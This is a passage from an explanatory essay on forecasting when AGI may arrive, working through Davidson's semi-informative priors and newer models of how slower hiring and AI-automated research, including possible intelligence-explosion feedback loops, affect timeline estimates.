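Davidson keeps the repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes. These are the start date, before which failures don't count as evidence; the definition of a trial; the first-trial probability, or the chance that the first trial succeeds; and a number he calls virtual successes, which determines how fast failures lower that chance.

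If the first trial has a 1/X chance of success and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). Suppose X is 100 and 100 trials have failed. The chance is then 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with 0.1, and 1/110 with ten. The fall to 1/1,100 is a huge drop after a result that was not very surprising, while 1/110 is barely a change. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

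With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). When we multiply these chances for m trials in a row, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

m/(n + m + X − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. If X is 300, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 is 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2%.

The first-trial probability makes the most difference, and it is also the hardest input to estimate. Davidson looked at four groups of comparable events:

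| Comparison | Reasoning | First-trial probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out failures | About 1/300, at least 1/3,000, or 1/50 on an optimistic view |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | The method shouldn't predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in a decade | Below 1/100 |
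| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | How often mathematicians solve an open one in a given year | About 1/170 |

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. A value of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years of work and 50% in the first 299.

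### A 1% rise in all the work done so far

In the version that counts researchers, a trial is a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years. If the total so far is one million, the next trial takes another 10,000, and at two million it takes 20,000.

Davidson derives this definition from the ideas production function and two assumptions. He sets λ to 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. He also assumes φ is below 1, so a field of constant size improves its technology by a smaller percentage each year. Technology is then proportional to cumulative effort to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is ½, for example, every 1% rise in cumulative effort improves technology by 2.01%, however much work came before.

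His other assumption is that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Together, the two assumptions imply that each 1% rise in cumulative effort also has a constant chance of producing it. Chips and most other fields provide quite good evidence for a φ below 1, but the second assumption is a judgment. He argues that we don't know even roughly how much research AGI will take, so the estimate should spread over several orders of magnitude. He also thinks that successive 1% improvements tend to involve similar amounts of real progress.

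A simpler definition would count every researcher-year as one trial. Under Laplace's rule, that gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. The definition has odd consequences even with a low first-trial probability. With effort growing 11% a year, the yearly chance of success would eventually settle at about 10% and stay there even after a thousand years of failure. The definition would also have implied in 1956 that AGI was much more likely to come after about 50 years of work than after 30 or 70, and Davidson sees no basis for such confidence.

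Because each trial is a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years, a field that keeps growing at its usual rate gets the same number of trials every year, however large it becomes. This is the same steady state as in the ideas production function. If the number of researchers has grown at a continuous rate g for a long time, the cumulative total equals the current number divided by g, so it also grows at rate g. Annual growth of 4.3% gives ln 1.043/ln 1.01 = 4.2 trials a year, and 11% gives 10.5.

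### The central case

The forecaster now needs a first-trial probability for the new kind of trial. Davidson reasons that if AI research had grown like a typical field, counting researchers should give the same forecast as counting years. For typical growth he uses 4.3% a year, Bloom and colleagues' figure for average growth in the number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014.

AI research grew faster than is typical, at 11% a year, which gives it 10.5 trials a year instead of 4.2. Each year of AI research therefore counts as 2.48 typical years. The 16 years to 2036 count as 39.7 typical years, and the 64 past years count as 158.7. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 39.7/(158.7 + 39.7 + 299), or 8.0%.

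This forecast has 2.48 times as many future trials as the calendar forecast, but its probability is only 1.9 times as high, because faster growth also means that more attempts have already failed. For the same reason, there is a limit to how far steady growth can raise the probability. As the growth rate rises, the 299 matters less, and the forecast approaches 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, which is almost the same as the result from Laplace's rule.

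Davidson's results for other growth rates show this flattening, especially when the first-trial probability is 1/50:

| Growth in research effort | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted (calendar years) | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 3% a year | 11% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 7% a year | 14% | 11% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 11% a year | 16% | 13% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
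| 16% a year | 17% | 15% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 21% a year | 17% | 16% | 11% | 5.3% |

His low estimate of 2% combines a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 with 7% growth, and his high estimate of 15% combines 1/100 with 16% growth. Varying the first-trial probability within his preferred range changes the forecast about as much as varying the growth rate across its whole range.

The forecast depends on the ratio of the 11% to the 4.3%, so the 4.3% matters as much as the 11%. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in some individual fields grew up to 8.6% a year. With that as the typical rate, the central forecast falls to 5.1%, not much above the calendar figure. Davidson acknowledges that the typical rate would ideally be the average for the fields he used to estimate the first-trial probability. Those were mostly successful fields, and successful fields tend to attract people. If they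 grew faster than American research as a whole, the 1/300 already reflects their rapid growth, and comparing AI with 4.3% counts the effect of rapid growth twice.

The calculation does not include r, the returns to research. This is convenient because estimates of r for AI vary widely, but it also means that the forecast would be the same even if a given rise in effort produced more progress in AI than in other fields.

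### Where the 11% came from

Davidson took his growth rate from the 2019 AI Index, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by an average of 11.4% a year over 20 years. His other sources gave different rates. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. OECD data showed total AI publications growing 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but only 3% a year over the last ten years of that period. The 3% is hard to believe as a measure of research effort, because deep learning was taking off in those years.

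He also estimated the field's growth from headcounts. One source counted 22,400 people who had published AI research in 2019. If there were ten AI researchers in 1956, the field grew 13% a year. A study by the Chinese technology company Tencent put the number of researchers at 200,000 in 2017, which implies 17% a year. The two totals differ by a factor of nine but the growth rates by only four percentage points, because over six decades even a large error in the final count, or in the guess of ten researchers in 1956, has little effect on the average rate.

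An error in estimating past growth has little effect on the forecast. Suppose effort grew 17% a year until 2020 and 11% afterwards. More trials would then have failed, which lowers the forecast. But after such fast growth, the cumulative total is small relative to each year's effort, so each new year increases it by a larger percentage, which raises the forecast. The two effects nearly cancel, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.2% instead of 8.0%.

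### The same calculation from the end of 2026

If AGI in Davidson's sense does not exist at the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, with ten years left until the end of 2036. If each calendar year counts equally, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/(70 + 10 + 299), or 2.6%. With research growing 11% a year, the ten years count as 24.8 and the 70 as 173.5, so the chance is 24.8/(173.5 + 24.8 + 299), or 5.0%.

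The denominator is the same as in the forecast made from 2020, which already counted the past six years as future ones. Ten years now remain instead of sixteen, so the new forecast is ten-sixteenths of the old one. Nearly all of the fall from 8% to 5% comes from the shorter time remaining, because six more years of failure reduce the chance of success per trial by only about 3%.

Faster hiring from now on would raise the forecast, but by less than the new growth rate suggests, because at 11% growth one year's work is only about a tenth of all the work done so far. If yearly effort starts to grow 21% a year, the cumulative total grows only 11.5% a year at first and 18.3% in the tenth year. Over the decade the total rises 4.1-fold, compared with 2.8-fold at 11% growth, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.7%. That chance would be 8.7% if the total itself grew 21% a year from the start.

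| Growth in yearly research effort | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Not counted (calendar years) | 2.6% |
| 8.8% a year throughout | 4.4% |
| 11% throughout | 5.0% |
| 17% throughout | 6.2% |
| 21% throughout | 6.8% |
| 11% until 2026, then 21% | 6.7% |
| 11% throughout, but the field doubles overnight at the end of 2026 | 7.2% |

The rates of 8.8% and 17% come from recent paper counts by Stanford HAI and ETO. Using one rather than the other changes this forecast by less than two percentage points. A sudden doubling of the field, which would be extraordinary, adds about two points. All these rows use a first-trial probability of 1/300, and changing that to 1/100 would raise the forecast in the 11% row from 5.0% to 8.3%. Better data on the number of researchers would therefore narrow the forecast only a little.

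### A later start and a different input

AI's early decades are arguably weak evidence, because computers were far too slow. Davidson therefore tries a start date of 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. That speed is his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate of what it takes to match the human brain. Ignoring failures before 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only slightly in the central case, from 8% to 10%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, the chance rises from 15% to 25%.

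The later start matters more in the high case because someone who expected AGI to be fairly easy should lower their estimate more after decades of failure, so ignoring those decades raises their estimate more. As of the end of 2026, the high case gives a 16% chance of AGI over the remaining ten years.

In another variant, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing yet used to develop a single AI system. To set the chance of success per trial, Davidson needed to know how much computing is equivalent to a given amount of research. He used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing. Cumulative research effort, growing at 11% a year, doubles about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five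 doublings of computing.

This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then uses $100 million of computing, and 13% if it uses $100 billion. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research in 2024, so the $100 million assumption now looks far too low. He also tried estimates based on biology, such as assuming a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the time a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years, and got between 12% and 22%. The average of all his computing forecasts was 15%, almost twice the forecast based on researchers.

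A forecaster can't add these variants together, because each assumes that one input drives progress. Davidson suggests combining labour and computing in a single trial definition, with an exponent for each, but leaves this to future work. Instead, he gives each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

He then adjusts the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. In 1956, the central researcher-year version implied a 35% chance of AGI by 2020 and the calendar version implied 18%, so the absence of AGI counts more heavily against the researcher-year version. If both start with a weight of 50%, the researcher-year version falls to 44%, so 64 years without AGI are only weak evidence about which is right. After these adjustments, his overall forecast for 2036 was 8%, with a low case of 1% and a high case of 18%.

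That forecast gives much later dates than the surveys. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reports that the combined probability reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100. Participants in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 2047 as the date for a 50% chance of a more demanding milestone.

### Is the first-trial probability arbitrary?

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* denied that there is any clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. Nobody can indeed point to the first 1% of AI research and say what its chance of success was.

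Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way of dividing up the work. Starting from a distribution over the total research that AGI will take would give the same forecasts. His calculations use rises of 0.01%, and smaller steps give the same results. Forecasters also don't have to judge the chance of success in the first trial directly, because they can judge it over a whole century instead. Anyone who thinks that a serious field had a 25% chance of reaching its main goal within its first hundred years has in effect chosen a first-trial probability of 1/300.

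This answers the objection that the number is meaningless, but not the objection that it is arbitrary. Another person could choose 10% or 50% for the first century from the same history, which would mean a first-trial probability of about 1/900 or 1/100, respectively. Davidson accepts this and encourages readers to enter their own values, but he gives reasons to avoid extremes. For example, a value above 1/20 would make the failure so far so surprising that anyone who had given even a modest chance to AGI being impossible would now have to consider its impossibility quite likely.

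Some readers worried that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything people have long hoped for, such as the philosopher's stone. He replies that the inputs would be very different, because no serious scientific field is working on the stone, people have been failing to find it for much longer, and the effort to find it is not growing. The reply is convincing for cases like the stone, but less so for other ambitious technologies with large research programmes, which should get forecasts similar to AGI's.

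### Do the trials depend on one another?

For any given value of p, the method assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, but later research builds on earlier research. Overall, the model gives the first year the highest chance of success, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957.

In reply, Davidson tested models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. Each achievement has its own series of trials, and AGI arrives when all the achievements are complete. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, so that only the timing within it could change. The chance in the early years fell sharply, as it should, but the calendar-year forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which the achievements must come one after another behaved similarly. After about 50 years of work, its yearly chance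 of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

The results stay close because these models contain no information about how many steps remain, and after several decades there may be only one. Adding that information can change the forecast greatly. Under Laplace's rule, a single achievement that researchers have sought without success since 1956 has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If two such achievements are still missing and are independent, the chance of getting both by then is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%.

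His reply therefore works only for someone who has no opinion about what is still missing. It also depends on keeping the chance for the first century fixed. A forecaster who concludes from the number of steps that AGI is harder than it looked should lower that chance too, which would lower the forecast.

### Progress that the method leaves out

The method's most serious limitation is that it uses no evidence about what AI systems can do. The period from 2021 to 2026 enters the calculation only as 63 more failed trials, which slightly reduce the chance that the next one succeeds. The result would be the same if AI had made no visible progress in those years.

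Davidson deliberately left this evidence out. He wanted an estimate that does not depend on judging how close AI is to human level, so that people who disagree about that could agree on a starting point. When he published it in March 2021, he expected that considering actual systems would lower the near-term forecast, because they were clearly far from AGI. He adjusted for this by assuming no AGI by 2025, which cut his overall forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. AI has since improved so quickly that the omitted evidence would now probably raise the near-term forecast.

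People enter a field partly because it is making progress, so rapid growth in the number of researchers is a sign that earlier research went well. Davidson notes that his model counts the extra trials from this growth but doesn't account for what the growth implies about how much work remains before human-level AI.

The 5% is therefore a prior, a probability to hold before looking at the state of the technology. To turn it into a forecast, a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely today's systems would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not. If they would be five times as likely, Bayes' rule raises 5% to 21%, and if ten times, to 34%. Starting from the calendar-year figure of 2.6%, the same evidence gives 12% and 21%. The choice to count researchers therefore still matters after the update, though probably less than the judgment about how strong the evidence is.

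## Forecasts in which hiring slows and AI systems do research

The forecasts in the previous section assume that people do all the research and that their number grows at a steady rate. Neither condition is likely to last, because the leading laboratories have more than doubled their staff each year since late 2022, a pace they can't sustain for long, and AI systems already do part of their work. Several newer models are designed to account for both slower hiring and research done by AI systems.

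### How far slower hiring moves the date

The best known of these forecasts is the *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 to replace the model behind its scenario *AI 2027*. The new model extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, then adjusts it for changes in computing power, staff and the help AI gives researchers. It projects the number of human staff at the leading AI company year by year. Projected staff growth slows over time because companies may run into limits on recruiting, investment, chips and energy.

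One of the model's milestones is a superhuman coder, a system that does as much as a company's coders would if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the best and working 30 times faster. With every parameter at its median, the old model gave January 2027 for this milestone and the new one gives December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the five-year difference to slower growth in computing and staff together, about two to a smaller boost from AI tools, one to including computing for experiments, and one to other parameter changes. It gives no separate figure for staff, but slower growth in either input delays the milestone, so slower hiring alone must account for less than a year.

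Other assumptions affect the forecasts far more. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing how quickly each doubling of task length becomes easier or harder can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, got 2034 from a plain exponential trend and 2030 with task length doubling every four months. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which favours the earlier date.

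Slower hiring affects the late forecasts most. Eli Lifland's distribution for fully automated coding has a median of mid-2032 but a 10% chance of a date after 2085. AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that the tail is this long partly because, in the model, computing and human labour grow more slowly in later years. If AI hasn't automated coding by the mid-2030s, each later year adds less progress.

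METR's own model, by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so L/(1−f) measures the number of people available for each one. If AI does half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others. The exponent α determines how much the workforce matters, and β, which equals 1 − φ in the ideas production function, determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

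In this model, the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and doubles in 2030, after which its growth slows gradually to 25% a year by 2058. The share f follows an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in the product of computing power and software efficiency.

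The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. METR found that changing the weight given to labour barely moves this date, while a higher β or slower automation delays it most. METR did not vary the hiring path. We solved METR's equations with every parameter at the midpoint of its range, then changed one assumption at a time. The table shows the resulting approximate dates.

| Change to the model | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks |
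|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
| Staff keep doubling every year after 2028 | Autumn 2032 |
| Laboratories stop hiring in January 2026 | Summer 2033 |
| AI never does a larger share of the research than in January 2026 | Autumn 2033 |
| Computing power stops growing in 2029 | 2070s |

Faster or slower hiring moves the forecast date by a few months in either direction. At these settings α is 0.21, so doubling the staff makes software progress only 16% faster.

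### Whether progress slows around 2030 without automation

METR argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it meets an obstacle, such as slower growth in computing and human labour from about 2030 with no breakthrough in design and no new way to turn spending into better AI. This suggests a simple argument that progress will slow around 2030 unless AI replaces human labour. In a steady state, software improves at a rate proportional to the growth of the inputs. Companies can't keep doubling their staff, so sustaining the rate of improvement would require another source of labour.

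Under the model's equations, if the human-only share of tasks fell 45% a year, the number of people available for each remaining task would still double annually, even with the workforce growing only 10% a year (1.1/0.55 = 2). In the midpoint run, the human-only share falls at almost this rate, from about 11.5% at the start of 2029 to 1% roughly four years later, so automation almost exactly makes up for the lost hiring.

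However, the argument overstates the importance of labour. With f held constant, software efficiency would eventually grow 3.4-fold a year at the input growth assumed before 2029. It would still grow 2.8-fold if only hiring slowed, and 2.1-fold if growth in computing also slowed to a doubling each year. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from computing, which automated researchers can't make up for in this model. If Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.8 for labour were right, slower hiring and the use of AI in place of new hires would both matter a great deal.

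### Three ways to count AI labour

METR's model measures AI labour by f, the share of tasks that are automated. METR assumes that AI does these tasks so fast that they never delay research, and that extra work on them cannot make up for neglecting the others. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−f). METR guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. The factor is 10 when f is 90% and 100 when f is 99%, but these factors apply to labour alone, and α shrinks them further.

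A forecaster can also skip modelling individual tasks and multiply the output of the human staff by an estimated speed-up. The old *AI 2027* model did this, but it wrongly had software efficiency growing twice as fast permanently if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research. In the ideas production function with φ below 1, a permanent doubling of effort gives only a limited lead over the path without it. Correcting this mistake and lowering the speed-ups expected from early systems delayed the forecast date of the superhuman coder by two years.

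The remaining option is to add AI systems to the count of human researchers. *GATE* (2025), a model by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, combines this with the task approach by converting computing power into digital workers that can do only the automated tasks. It also includes the wider economy, so output from AI pays for more investment in AI. According to AI Futures Project, the model gives 2034 for AGI with its median parameters.

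None of these methods accounts for a system that is better than people at deciding what to work on. The AI Futures Model therefore treats "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding. It estimates whether, once AI has automated all the research, better taste alone could make each doubling of the research speed-up come sooner than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. These results depend on a guess about how quickly AI's research taste improves, and nobody has measured that skill well.

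### Whether software improves faster than the effort it needs

If AI systems do the research and better software allows more of them to run, software progress leads to more research and further progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether this feedback loop would speed up or peter out if AI had automated all AI research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

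They explain it with an imaginary computer that runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles from one doubling to the next.

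If r is the returns to research, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 1, the pace is constant. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. The formula then gives infinitely many doublings within three months, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration.

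Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, and it puts r between 1 and 4. This range is based on the estimates described earlier for vision and other kinds of software, plus an allowance for new abilities, which measures of efficiency don't capture. But researchers made that progress with ever more computing power, and some of their discoveries may have depended on it. With hardware held constant, Forethought's range falls to between 0.5 and 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, each takes 29% less time.

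The top of the original range is based on a weak count of researchers. Across many kinds of algorithm, median efficiency rose 28% a year. Forethought estimated research effort from American programming jobs, which grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. These imply growth of roughly 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. But very few programmers work on improving such algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the effort behind the progress. The report treats the estimate with great caution.

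### Growth rates of 25-fold and 4%

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the growth of AI and human research effort. It measures AI effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. On current trends, the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of the annual growth rates, 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling times, it grows about 80 times faster.

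Growth like this has almost no effect on total research effort until AI does a noticeable share of the work. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. After a year, people contribute 104 and AI 25, for a total of 129. After two years, the total is 733, of which AI contributes 625. A forecast extrapolated from the human workforce alone would underestimate total effort by about 1% at the start and about 85% two years later.

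The 25-fold rate is probably too high. The tenfold yearly fall in cost is based on the prices that AI companies charge, which also fall when chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the figure with the tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. But they note in a footnote that doubling the efficiency of running a model takes about four times the effective training compute, so tenfold growth would make AI only 3.2 times cheaper to run each year. A separate estimate, based on the prices of open models with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, also finds a 3.2-fold yearly fall in cost. At that rate, AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year, and going from 1% of human effort to parity would take a little over two years instead of 17 months.

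Even eightfold growth is far greater than 4%. The more serious doubt is whether twice as many copies of a system contribute as much as twice as many researchers, as the calculation assumes. It also assumes that laboratories keep using the same share of computing power for research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their estimate is too low, because a company can also use better software to run smarter systems instead of more of them. They cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. The example supports their point about smarter systems, but it also shows that many weaker minds may add little.

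### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, starts from the same weakness. The usual ideas production function implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of computing power supplies on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do.

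With fixed hardware and a fixed human staff, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, but people still limit progress on the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each gets less, because in this model only efficiency gains create additional AI workers.

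Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth of research effort, g_R, and holds if the ratio is above 1. For efficiency the ratio is r again, this time for the cost of running AI. Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and laboratory staff at 0.86, which gives 1.07. For capability the formula is

r_C = k s g_h / ((1−σ) g_R)

Here g_h is the growth of METR's task length, and s is the share of that growth that comes from better software (46%). The parameter k, 1.31, describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. At this value, each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The elasticity σ measures how far work on one task can replace work on another. The result is about 3.45, well above 1.

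Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values:

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree, and the model leaves out experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a firmer result. Knowing how fast efficiency truly grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 11% for the growth of research effort.

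That 11% may understate how much the result depends on the count of researchers, because Tadepalli considers only staff growth between about 90% and 216% a year. The efficiency ratio would be 1.96 if staff grew 60% a year, the figure Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, and about 11 if staff grew 8.8% a year, the growth rate of AI papers. The earlier estimates of r had the same weakness.

### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

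*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, also separates efficiency from capability, but it concentrates on measuring overall elasticities instead of building them up from tasks. These elasticities describe how much more research gets done when AI improves by 1%, and how much that research improves AI in turn. The feedback loop sustains itself only if the resulting improvement in AI is large enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

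METR's model allows a rough version of this test. A 1% improvement in software raises the amount of human labour per remaining task by v × f percent, where v measures how easily better AI turns into more automation and f is the share of tasks automated. Multiplying by α gives the effect on the pace of progress, which must exceed β to pass the test. At the midpoints, with f at 37.5%, the product is about 0.03 and β is 0.65, so the feedback exists but is less than a twentieth as strong as it would need to be. Even with the most favourable values in METR's ranges and nearly every task automated, the product is 0.23, still below the β of 0.3.

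In this model, automation still reaches 99% in the early 2030s because computing power keeps growing. A forecast that AI will automate most AI research is therefore separate from a forecast that the process will then run by itself, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the other.

### What the laboratories report

Nearly all the direct measurements come from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, divides the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. By this self-reported measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. As Tadepalli notes,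 Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them task by task.

If AI fully automated the 26% of tasks it leads, the speed-up would be 1/(1−0.26), or 1.35, near the bottom of METR's guess for the start of the year. The need to supervise AI on those tasks makes the true figure lower, although AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

The rise from 1% to 26% in the share of work that Claude leads is harder to interpret. On the S-curve that METR uses, it is nearly eight times the movement that the midpoint settings allow in six months. If the share kept moving along the curve at that speed, it would reach 99% by mid-2027. More likely, many tasks were already close to the threshold for "leads", and a better model moved them past it at the same time. The share would then jump even if the amount of human work saved rose smoothly.

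Anthropic also says, in Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (2026), that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is compatible with a modest speed-up in research. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI saves 80% of that, research goes 1.47 times as fast, or less if researchers spend some of the saved time reading the code.

OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, not accelerating.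 A flat score over a few months is evidence against the view that there is already a strong feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but only weak evidence against a loop that is expected to start slowly.

Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work don't help much. Several told Forethought that an early coding assistant had made them roughly twice as productive at programming. If programming is half of their work, that makes them only 1.33 times as productive overall. METR's range of 1.33 to 2 also comes partly from asking people. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from careful studies, repeated every six months, of how much AI speeds up coding, but nobody has such a series.

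### What 30,000 agents are worth

Suppose a laboratory with 2,000 researchers runs 30,000 AI agents at once. Counting each agent as one researcher, its workforce grows sixteenfold to 32,000. Its research would speed up by much less than that, for several reasons.

AI agents may need far more time than people to do the same work. Forethought considers a case in which an agent has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million agents do as much as a few thousand experts. At a ratio of 3,000 to one, 30,000 agents would equal ten experts. The ratio would fall as software became more efficient, and it is already much lower for many coding tasks. But it varies too much between tasks for any single ratio to fit them all.

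Someone also has to check the results. Suppose each agent finishes one piece of work a day that would have taken a person two hours, and checking it takes one hour. If the 2,000 researchers spend half of an eight-hour day checking, they get through 8,000 pieces and leave the other 22,000 unchecked. The checked work saves 16,000 hours but takes 8,000 to check, so the net gain is 8,000 hours, or a day's work from 1,000 researchers. If a quarter of the checked work is wrong, the gain falls to the work of 500 researchers. Running more agents adds nothing until people can check faster or trust the results without checking.

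Even agents as good as human researchers would have to share the laboratory's computers. With 32,000 workers, each gets a sixteenth of the computing power for experiments that a researcher had before, and running the agents also uses some of the laboratory's computing power. At the midpoint of METR's range for α, the weight it gives to labour, sixteen times the labour makes software progress only 1.8 times as fast. Across the full range, the speedup is between about 1.3 and 2.4 times.

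Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. This matters mainly when the laboratory uses them to check one another or to judge which idea is best, and less when they work on unrelated problems. If n judges make errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their opinions is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 agents are as good as about ten independent judges. Human researchers' errors are also correlated, because they share training and fashions, but probably less so, because their brains differ.

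Defenders of fast timelines can reply that counting agents leaves out much of what AI contributes, because AI also makes human researchers more productive. Forethought expects plentiful AI labour to find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, stop them as soon as the result is clear and compare each result with everything already known. This would get more out of the same computers, so the factor of 1.8 may be too low. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that well-planned small experiments can replace some large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an AI researcher, unlike any person, can be an expert in many fields at once.

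The reply is a good reason to include AI's help in a forecast, but a forecaster should count that help only once. In the example with checking, the laboratory does as much work as 3,000 researchers would without AI. We can describe that as 2,000 staff plus 1,000 extra researchers, or as 2,000 staff who are each 50% more productive. A forecaster who takes the 50% gain from a staff survey and then adds the agents as 1,000 researchers would count 4,000.

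## How much AI research aims at general intelligence

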